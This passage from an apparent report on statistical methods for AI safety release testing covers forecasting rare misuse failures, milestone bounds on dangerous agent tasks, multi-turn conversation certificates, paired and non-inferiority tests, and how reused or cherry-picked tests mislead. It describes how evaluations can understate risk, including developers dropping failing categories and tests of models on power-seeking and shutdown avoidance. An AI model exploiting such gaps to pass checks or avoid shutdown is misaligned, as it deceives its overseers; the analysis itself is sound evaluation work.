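Suppose a fit gives a Q(100) of one in a million and a Q(1,000) of one in 10,000. These are 10^-6 and 10^-4, so the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4. Under the power law, it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts, 1.8 at 100,000 and 1.2 at a million. In a day of one million conversations, the model would then fail on the worst prompt about 6.5% of the time, although a tester who drew one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failure.

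The main test concerned misuse. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For most of this work, they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing harmful information, rather than grading its answers. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, which makes large experiments practical, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

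When the researchers projected from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on (geometric) average, and a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts those are.

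The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a release decision because they make the model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Fitting only the top ten scores is therefore an improvement, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

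Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment closer to a real safety test. They drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on ordinary instructions. With 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown, the forecasts missed the highest probability by five percentage points on average. They missed by 14 points on average when no system prompt in the test had reached 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

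A model whose worst prompt fails 6.5% of the time may still be far below a limit of 0.1% over all conversations, so the highest per-prompt probability can't be used as the overall failure rate. Forecasting it is more useful when a single failure is unacceptable, as with a recipe for a nerve agent. For that case, the researchers also forecast the probability of at least one failure among n prompts, 1 − Π(1 − p_i), which can be high when n is large even if every prompt has a low chance of failing. Starting from 1,000 prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

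This method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same population, and that the ten worst test prompts belong to the same tail as the worst later ones. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such conversation, in which case the fitted line doesn't reflect these failures. In a million conversations a day, the format would appear about 20 times and cause about ten failures. The experiments also tested extrapolation only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. One day of the hypothetical model's traffic is 500 times the size of a 2,000-prompt test, which is within that range, but a month of traffic is 15,000 times the size.

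Measuring per-prompt probabilities takes the most computation, which importance sampling can reduce. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the 70% were rewordings of requests that the method had already measured. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method predicts failures on new subjects.

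### Bounding a long task through its steps

An agent that succeeds at a long, dangerous task once in 10,000 tries might fail every attempt in an ordinary test. Testers can learn more by starting the agent at each step, from a prepared state, and checking whether it completes that step. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) introduced this milestone method. On one four-step task, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every step.

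Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derived their limits on the number of attempts from this record. If the agent passes the four steps with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance of 40 failed runs is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10

At 97.5% confidence, the record rules out every combination that makes this chance less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the probability of passing all four steps in a row is highest when the probability of passing each step is 8.8%. The probability of passing all four is then 0.006%, or about one in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a much weaker upper bound of 8.8%.

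An agent that starts over after each failure must pass all four steps in a row to finish. In B attempts at individual steps, such a run can end in at most B − 3 places, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. That stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, so its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at most ten attempts.

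The gap grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of finishing a four-step task within a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean runs if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they need about 16 million. Testers therefore have to establish what the agent loses when it fails before they count runs. The loss could be its access to a computer, the files it has written or only the time it spent.

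Multiplying the four 8.8% probabilities to get 0.006% requires a strong assumption, which is that at every step, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared state. Testing the steps separately cannot confirm this. Suppose that in 5% of real environments someone has left an administrator's password exposed, and an agent that finds it can pass every step. Testing each step separately would give a success rate of 5% per step, and multiplying those would give 0.0006% for the whole task. The true rate would be 5%, about 8,000 times higher. The agent would fail all of forty separate runs 13% of the time, so the clean record would not be unusual.

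The advantage disappears without an assumption about how successes are related. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by the software reliability researchers Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, which implies that 40 component tests without a failure would support a bound of only about 9%, roughly the same as 40 tests of the whole task. They also cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can understate how often an agent completes the full task.

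The bound also holds only if the agent follows the route that the testers divided into steps. It does not apply if the agent finds a way to skip the hardest step or reaches the goal by a method nobody listed. The milestone method is therefore most convincing when a task has few possible routes and testers have compared at least some prepared states with states that the agent reached by itself.

### Certificates for whole conversations

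A conversation also has steps, and a model may refuse a harmful request at first but answer it after several harmless-looking questions. The simplest way to bound the risk is to find a minimum probability of a safe answer that holds at every turn, whatever came before, and multiply it across the turns. If that minimum is 99%, a conversation has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for ten turns and at least a 60% chance for 50. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to make this bound fall more slowly in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They group similar states of a conversation and bound the risk within each group and in moving between groups. In experiments on six models, conversations were safer than the certified bounds, as they should be if the assumptions hold. But nobody can test every possible state of a conversation,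 so the guarantee for each turn has to rest on something other than a count of safe answers.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole conversation as one test case, which avoids the need for a guarantee at each turn. Its framework, C3LLM, links questions with similar meanings to form a graph, then randomly picks a sequence of questions from it. The model answers them in order with the earlier exchange in view, and a grader checks whether any answer reveals a specified harmful target, such as how to make a toxin. Because the sampled conversations are independent, the exact method gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a conversation sampled this way contains such an answer.

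Wang and colleagues define several versions of the random process that represents the user. One picks questions independently. Another follows connections in the graph so that each question leads naturally to the next, and it can force the conversation to end on a harmful question. In an adaptive version, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful target if the model answered the last one and further away if it refused.

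The results are mostly evidence of danger. The worst combination of model and process was DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, where the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic answer exceeded 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risks. Three of the six researchers work at Amazon, and their summary for general readers, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, attributes Nova Premier's result largely to built-in filters that often block unsafe content. The comparison is therefore between products with their filters, and the models themselves might rank differently.

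Each bound applies only to the process that generated the conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that the 100 questions in 20 five-question test conversations can form up to ten billion different sequences. A random sample can support a bound for all ten billion, but they all use the same 100 questions. If the model fails only when asked in Swahili, or after a user uploads a file, the certificate gives no information about that failure unless the graph includes such questions.

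A certificate can also cover a much smaller population than readers might expect. *Lumos* (2025), a separate system for certifying language models, includes a test that draws 1,000 three-turn conversations from a hand-made graph of seven questions. If no question appears twice in a conversation, there are at most 210 possible sequences. If none of the 1,000 conversations showed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, but only for these sequences. Testing others would require writing more questions.

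Sampling whole conversations does not reduce the work of finding rare failures, either. Supporting an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still requires 2,995 conversations without a failure, each with several answers to generate and grade. But the test can reveal failures that build up over several turns, which a test of single prompts would miss.

### Predicting when the first failure will come

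A user who can keep asking for new answers will care less about the probability of an unsafe answer than about how many tries it takes to get one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting a lower bound, L, on this number for each prompt. For example, if answers are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, L at 90% confidence is 106, because there is a 90% chance that the first 105 answers are all safe.

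The method borrows from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to predict how long patients will live when some are still alive at the end of a study. A prompt with no unsafe answer in 500 tries is like a patient who outlives the study, because its time to failure is known only to be more than 500 tries. The researchers train a model to predict the time to failure from the text of the prompt. They then check its predictions on a separate set of prompts and choose the least cautious setting at which no more than an estimated 10% of prompts fail earlier than predicted.

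To limit the number of answers to what the check needs, they sample only some of the prompts in this second set, choosing them at random with a known probability for each. They then weight each selected prompt by the inverse of its selection probability, as in importance sampling. The developer has to fix the number of answers for each prompt before seeing any answers.

Unlike an estimated failure probability, the bound remains valid even if answers to the same prompt depend on each other, such as when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal. The prompts must still be drawn independently from one population, and the attacker must react the same way in the test as in use.

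In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B completed about 99,000 sentence openings from a public collection, and an automatic classifier labelled the completions as toxic or not. After about 30 million completions, the calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of new prompts at every sampling budget tested. A simpler way of distributing the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The researchers treated the classifier's labels as correct, so the bounds predict when the classifier will first label a completion toxic, which may be earlier or later than a person would.

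The 90% is an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer cannot pick the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. The bounds that fail could all be for prompts on one subject, such as medical questions, and the average would still be correct. For a service with a million different prompts a day, a 90% guarantee allows 100,000 of them to fail sooner than predicted.

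The experiment also capped every bound below 2,400 answers, so a prompt that fails once in a million answers could receive the same bound as one that fails once in 50,000. Capped bounds are enough to limit how often a user may regenerate an answer, or to send risky prompts to a stricter filter. For a failure that must not happen even once in a million conversations, the developer would need a much higher cap and many more samples, and the bounds would still cover only prompts like those in the calibration set.

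## Comparisons with the previous model and many metrics at once

Showing that a new model is no worse than the one it replaces does not show that either model is below the limit. It also allows a slow decline. If each release may be 0.05 percentage points worse than the last, ten releases can each pass their own comparison and together add half a point, five times the hypothetical developer's limit of 0.1%. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, mention two ways to prevent this. The developer can compare every release with the same fixed reference model, or keep a running total of the losses it has accepted.

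### How many prompts a comparison needs

A comparison usually needs more prompts than a bound on one model's failure rate, because chance affects both counts. According to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim is a 50% reduction. If each model answers its own set of n prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

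Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% and 20% of the time. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, whereas 299 prompts with no failures are enough to show that a single model's failure rate is below 1%. With 2,000 prompts per model, the developer would miss the fall from 1% to 0.5% 43% of the time. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000 prompts per model.

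### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

Suppose the old model fails on four of 2,000 prompts and the new one on eight of another 2,000. If the two models were equally safe, a split at least this unfavourable to the new model would occur about 19% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. But the data are also compatible with the new model's failure rate being almost half a percentage point higher. A smaller test would be even less likely to show a significant difference, so developers who release whenever they find none have a reason to test less.

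Identical results on a small test do not rule out a large difference. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares how models respond to valid and flawed problems under different prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid problems under either of two prompts, but the 95% interval for the difference between the prompts ran from −16 to +16 percentage points.

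A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a *margin*, the largest increase in the failure rate that it will accept, and assumes that the new model is worse by at least that much. It releases the model only if the results contradict this assumption, which requires the upper bound on the increase to be below the margin. In the example with four and eight failures, that bound is about 0.48 points, so the new model fails the test for any smaller margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends such tests when the new model has another advantage, such as lower cost, and only has to avoid being meaningfully worse.

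Zhang and colleagues calculate how much the direction of the test matters for an update that lowers the true score by 0.20, four times the tolerated 0.05, when the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the harm is statistically significant would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

It is easy to confuse detecting no regression with establishing equivalence. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which tests a system that adds domain knowledge to a model's prompts, distinguishes the two. A judge scored answers from 0 to 5, and the equivalence margin was fixed in advance at 0.25. For one model, the interval for the change in score on general questions ran from 0.00 to +0.13, which establishes equivalence within the margin. In a test with five models, the interval for the riskiest group of questions ran from −0.63 to +0.05. That interval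 includes zero but extends well past the margin, so the paper claims only that it detected no regression.

The margin has to suit the decision. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two percentage points for accuracy, roughly the smallest difference its comparisons can detect, and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Two points would be 20 times the hypothetical developer's limit. A margin of 0.05 points would be more sensible, but if both models fail 0.1% of the time, the comparison needs about 49,000 prompts per model to give the new one an 80% chance of passing.

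If the new model passes all 2,000 independent prompts, we can bound how much worse it is than its predecessor without knowing the predecessor's failure rate. The new model's failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, so at that confidence it is less than 0.15 percentage points worse than any predecessor, even one that never fails.

### Running both models on the same prompts

When both models answer the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty affect both scores alike and largely cancel out. The results below are invented and assume 2,000 shared prompts.

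| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 1,966 | 4 |
| **Old model fails** | 14 | 16 |

The old model failed 30 times and the new one 20 times. If the developer ignored the pairing, the one-sided p-value would be about 7.7%. This is the probability of an improvement at least this large if the models were equally safe.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 18 prompts on which the models disagree. If the models are equally prone to failure, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that four or fewer of 18 tosses come up heads is 1.5%, so the improvement is now significant. A common approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare 19 models, is

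χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. Here it gives 81/18, or 4.5, above the 3.84 needed for significance at 5% in a two-sided test.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. In the table, the correlation is about 0.65, and pairing has the same effect as using 2.7 times as many prompts. In 2024, Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. At a correlation of 0.5, about 1,900 shared prompts would be enough to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 3,700 separate prompts per model without pairing.

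Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on a public leaderboard, using 40 comparisons between five open models on four tests. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired method. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the test still had too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap as large as the one observed. These 11 included all seven gaps of two percentage points or less and none of the gaps above five points. Such a shortfall means that the test is too small to separate the two models reliably, not that the models are equal.

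Kotawala also found an easy mistake to make when planning such tests. Several standard calculators give the number of questions per model for separate samples, and a user might multiply that number by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. This gives about half the questions needed, because the difference between two models includes the variation of both and the shortcut counts only one. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028, which reduces the power from the intended 80% to about 50%.

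Pairing does not remove the problem of related test cases. Two neighbouring models on another leaderboard differed by 6.6 points, a gap that would take only 432 independent questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, the number of questions needed rose to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the test.

### Paired tests with few disagreements

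Two versions of a model often disagree on very few prompts in a safety test. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines whether speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers makes it less safe. In one mode, the fast and normal versions disagreed on only two to four of 953 prompts for each of three model pairs, and McNemar's test found no significant difference. The test could not have found one, because even if all four disagreements had gone the same way, the two-sided p-value would have been 12.5%.

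The small number of disagreements is better evidence than the p-value. Four disagreements in 953 independent prompts imply a true share below about 1%, and the failure rate can't have changed by more than that share. This limit is tighter than the three-point margin in the paper's equivalence test, but still ten times the hypothetical developer's limit.

For tests with fewer than 100 cases, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In simulations, the exact test gave false positives about 1% of the time, far below the intended 5%, and detected 28% of real differences. Mid-p gave 1.9% false positives and detected 33%, though its false-positive rate reached almost 8% in some scenarios. For the interval around the difference, which a non-inferiority test needs, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price method because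 its coverage did not fall below 90% in any scenario.

*The Frontier Must Grow*, a 2026 paper on a small model that trains on tasks it proposes itself, describes an automatic release rule that combines these methods. A new version replaces the current one only if it does significantly better in a paired test that counts each family of related tasks once. Its accuracy also may not drop by more than five percentage points on any earlier version's test, or by more than two on a general test. As written, these two limits apply to the observed drop. A model whose true drop is exactly five points would therefore meet the five-point limit about half the time, whereas a non-inferiority test would pass it at most 5% of the time.

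### Forty metrics and an unchanged model

A system card may report dozens of metrics, such as failure rates for fraud, self-harm and weapons in several languages. Suppose the developer tests 40 independent metrics for a decline in safety at the 5% level, and the new model is as safe as the old one on all of them. The probability of at least one false regression is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the expected number is two.

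Several tests are less likely to produce at least one false alarm if they are related than if they are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs for a difference. At least one pair showed a false difference in 19% of runs, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests.

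In real data from six open models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three missed the corrected cut-off of 0.0033 under another defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

The most common corrections are Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg. The table applies them to invented p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, for six possible regressions.

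| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Privacy | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Self-harm | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Hate speech | 0.033 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Weapons | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Medical advice | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

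Without any correction, the developer would report five regressions.

**Bonferroni** divides 5% by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.0083, to every p-value. Only fraud passes.

**Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and the same cut-off, 0.05/6. After each regression it finds, it divides 0.05 by the number of tests that remain, so the next cut-off is 0.05/5, then 0.05/4. Fraud and privacy count as regressions. Self-harm does not, because its p-value of 0.027 is above 0.05/4 (0.0125), and the procedure stops there.

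Under **Benjamini-Hochberg**, each metric's cut-off is 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The developer finds the lowest row whose p-value is within its cut-off, and reports that row and every row above it. That row is hate speech, with a p-value of 0.033 against a cut-off of 0.0333, so the developer reports four regressions, including self-harm, even though self-harm's p-value is above its own cut-off. Software often reports *adjusted p-values* instead, using a formula given in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). The formula multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. A metric's adjusted p-value is the smallest result in its own row or any row below. Self-harm and hate speech both get 0.0495.

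Bonferroni and Holm keep the probability of even one false alarm among the reported regressions at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm finds every regression that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the share of reported regressions that are false alarms at or below 5% on average, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. This suits a developer who wants a list of problems to investigate. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes the method as common in exploratory work.

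Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. Kotawala calculates that applying the Bonferroni correction to 40 tests multiplies the number of cases needed by 2.11 and raises the number of leaderboard comparisons with too few questions from 11 to 14. A developer can avoid much of this loss of power by naming one main test in advance. *FutureBench* (2026) does this for one comparison and labels all its other significance tests exploratory and uncorrected.

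Arawjo compared corrections for tests of several models on the same small set of cases. Romano-Wolf, which resamples the data to measure how the comparisons are related, was the best with at least 30 cases. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure instead if there are fewer than 30 cases or if any model has fewer than five of the rarer outcome. The second condition covers most release tests, since a model at the 0.1% limit would average two failures in 2,000 prompts. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm by ruling out logically impossible combinations. For example, if models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. For intervals that should all hold together, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni.

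### When every metric must pass

The weapons result in the table, with its p-value of 0.048, is not significant after any of the three corrections. The corrections reduce false alarms, but the greater danger in a release decision is missing a real regression. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lowered the score in one category by 0.022, just beyond the tolerated 0.020, with 512 cases per category. Under a rule to release the update unless the harm was statistically significant, it was released 92.7% of the time with one category. With 32 categories and a Bonferroni correction, it was released 99.7% of the time, because the correction made harm even harder to detect. When the update had to pass an exact non-inferiority test in every category, it was released only 2.6% of the time, without any correction. The breach was tiny, so these releases would have done little damage, but a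 promise to release unacceptable models at most 5% of the time must cover small breaches too.

No correction was necessary because the update had to pass in every category. Berger (1980) proved that this holds in general in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests.

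If a model breaches the limit for weapons, the developer can release it only when it passes the weapons test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 39 tests can only block the release, so the overall probability of a false pass is also at most 5%. This holds for any number of metrics, however they are related. The worst case is a model that barely breaches one limit and is excellent on everything else. If it breached two limits and the tests were independent, it would pass at most 0.25% of the time.

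Statisticians call a rule that requires a model to pass every test an *intersection-union test*. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, warn that such tests often have poor power, which here means that good models often fail. If a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, it has only a 67% chance of passing them all. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs a 99.4% chance on each one.

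Zero-failure tests make this much worse. Suppose each of the 40 metrics has its own 2,995 prompts and a limit of 0.1%. A model that fails 0.01% of the time on every metric, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing any one test but only about a six-in-a-million chance of passing all 40. To have a 67% chance of passing them all, it would need a failure rate of one in 300,000. If the developer instead uses 10,510 prompts per metric, about 420,000 in total, and allows up to five failures on each metric, the model with a 0.01% failure rate passes all 40 tests about 97% of the time, and the false-pass probability is still 5%.

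Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they tested updates to small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit and tolerated a loss of three percentage points. Their test makes few assumptions and is therefore cautious, and with so few images its margin of error was about 41 points. Every update failed, even in a later experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. Even an update with no observed loss would have needed roughly 6,700 images per digit to pass.

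The rule changes if the developer publishes 40 upper bounds and claims that all of them hold. With 95% confidence in each, about two of the 40 could be wrong, and readers may pick out whichever bounds interest them. Bonferroni's method requires 99.875% confidence in each bound. A test that allows no failures then needs 6,682 prompts per metric to support a limit of 0.1%, about 2.2 times the 2,995 needed at 95% confidence.

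A developer who claims an improvement on *at least one* metric also needs a correction. With 40 unchanged and independent metrics, the chance of finding at least one false improvement is 87%, the same as for a false regression.

### How an average hides a failing category

Combining all the metrics into one score avoids multiple tests, but the average can hide a large failure in one category. Suppose the old model fails 1% of the time in each of 40 equally weighted categories. The new model fails 0.8% of the time in 39 of them and 5% of the time on requests about weapons. Its average failure rate is about 0.9%, so it looks better than the old model, although it is five times as likely to help with a weapon.

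A test with no failures has the same weakness. If the developer's 2,000 prompts consist of 50 in each of 40 categories and none produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% for the equal mixture of categories. For any single category, the bound from its 50 prompts is 5.8%. If all 40 bounds have to hold simultaneously, each rises to 12.5%.

A model can pass the test in every category and still have a worse average than the previous model, because each test allows a slight decline within the margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise a developer who also cares about the average to test it as one more metric.

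### Metrics chosen after seeing the results

Every method in this section assumes that the developer chose the metrics, categories and margins before seeing the results. Suppose the 2,000 prompts in 40 categories produce three failures, each in a different category. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.39%. The developer could decide that those three categories were badly written or out of scope, and report only the other 37. That would leave 1,850 prompts with no failures and an apparent upper bound of 0.16%. A developer could remove the failures of any model this way if it had only a few scattered ones.

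No correction can repair a result that the developer picked after looking through many, because corrections depend on the number of tests it could have reported. A developer who looks through ten languages, four prompt lengths and five kinds of user has 200 combinations to choose from, even if it publishes only one. Dividing 5% by the number of published results would ignore the other 199. Requiring every metric to pass fails too, because that rule's guarantee covers only the metrics that remain on the list.

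To prevent this, the developer can write down the full list of tests and the pass rule in advance, as Kotawala did for the leaderboard comparisons and as Zhang and colleagues require in their release procedure. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* goes further. It marks which comparisons were planned and reports each p-value with two Holm corrections, one for the 28 planned tests and one for all 40. A pattern that the developer notices only afterwards can still be real and worth investigating, but the developer has to test it on new prompts to show that it is.

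## What happens when a test is used again

New prompts take work to write and check, so developers usually test every version of a model on the same prompts. The first version's score is unbiased, but later scores can be misleading because the developer has by then used the test to decide which version to keep or what to change.

### Picking the best of twenty versions

Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs each on the same 1,000 prompts. Each version fails ten times on average. If their errors are independent, the version with the fewest failures fails only about 4.6 times on average. If the developer picks that version, its measured failure rate will average about 0.46%, less than half its true rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

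The problem gets worse as the developer compares more versions. The last column shows how often the winning version's 95% upper bound falls below the true rate of 1% when the bound is calculated as if no other version had been tested.

| Versions compared | Average failure rate shown by the best | Chance that its upper bound is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.46% | 44% |
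| 100 | 0.31% | 95% |

A zero-failure test has the same weakness. If 20 versions all fail exactly 0.1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through the developer's 2,000 prompts without a failure. With the full 2,995 prompts, each version has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is still 64%.

Picking the model with the best test score inflates that score less when the candidates are versions of one model, because they tend to fail on the same prompts. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured this inflation in groups of three related language models tested on 256 items. When the task was to sort bank customers' questions, the best of three scored 1.7 percentage points higher than on independent items. For three equally accurate models with independent errors, the difference would have been about 2.3 points.

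If the developer sets the list of versions before the test, a Bonferroni correction like the one for many metrics makes the bound valid again. With 20 versions, each bound needs 99.75% confidence. A version with 2,000 clean results then has an upper bound of 0.30% instead of 0.15%, and supporting the 0.1% limit takes 5,989 clean cases, twice the usual number.

### Repaired failures and leaked prompts

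A developer also reuses a test when it fixes the failures the test found and runs the test again. Suppose the model fails three of the 2,000 prompts, the staff retrain it on those three, and the second run is clean. The retraining may have removed a general weakness, or it may have only taught the model the right answers to those three prompts. If it only taught those answers, the second run would be clean whether the remaining failure rate was 0.01% or 1%, so the result would be no evidence about the rate.

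The first run's upper bound of 0.39% applies to the old version. It carries over to the repaired version only if the repair made nothing else worse, and repairs can introduce new faults, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. The second run does show that the repair worked on the three known failures and caused no failures on the other 1,997 prompts.

Contamination happens when test prompts enter the training data, for example because someone posted them on a website whose text the developer later collected. The score then partly measures memory. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tried the most extreme case by training models directly on the test items. On one test, small networks that normally classified 54% to 65% of the items correctly got all of them right after this training. Test prompts make up a tiny share of a language model's training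 data, so the effect there should be smaller, but a developer cannot tell from the score how large it is.

All three routes invalidate the simple bound. Only selection from a fixed list is easy to correct for, because the number of versions on the list determines the size of the correction. There is no such number for a repair or a leak.

A fresh test restores the bound in all three cases. If the developer freezes the model and then draws new prompts from the same population, those prompts can't have influenced the model's selection, repairs or training. The winner of the 20 versions would again average ten failures in 1,000. The new prompts must differ in substance from the old ones, because rewordings of leaked or repaired prompts would bring the problem back. Each fresh test works only once, and a developer who keeps drawing fresh tests until the model passes one needs a different correction.

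### Reacting to earlier scores

Developers usually use the results for one version to decide what to try next, rather than fixing 20 versions in advance. Statisticians call such a sequence of tests adaptive, and it can make the test results far less reliable than picking the best version from a fixed list does.

For k versions fixed in advance and n independent prompts, the probability that any observed failure rate is off by more than ε is at most

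2k × exp(−2ε²n)

This cautious formula requires about 33,400 prompts to keep the estimates for 20 versions within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and 56,400 for 2,000 versions. A hundred times as many versions need only 69% more prompts because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that invalidates this calculation. A contestant has to guess 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and sees the score of each list of guesses submitted. The contestant submits random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final list by majority vote of the kept lists on each label. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

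After 1,000 random lists, the final list should score about 61%, although the contestant knows nothing about the task and would score 50% on new labels. The best single list of the 1,000 would score only about 52.6%. The error from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases. To keep that error constant, a test that publishes every score has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions.

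This can happen without anyone intending an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. Each case had 10,000 randomly generated attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst had 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 held out for checking, kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50% when the labels are random. The held-out cases no longer provided an independent check because the analyst had already used them to choose the attributes.

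### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose keeping the held-out cases behind a program, called Thresholdout, that reveals as little as possible about them. In the description of the program below, the "training set" for a release test could be a set of development prompts that staff can inspect freely.

1. The developer sets a threshold, an amount of random noise, and a budget for the number of times the program may reveal a held-out result.
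2. For each new version, the program calculates the average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some noise, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the held-out score is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added, and subtracts one from the budget.
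5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

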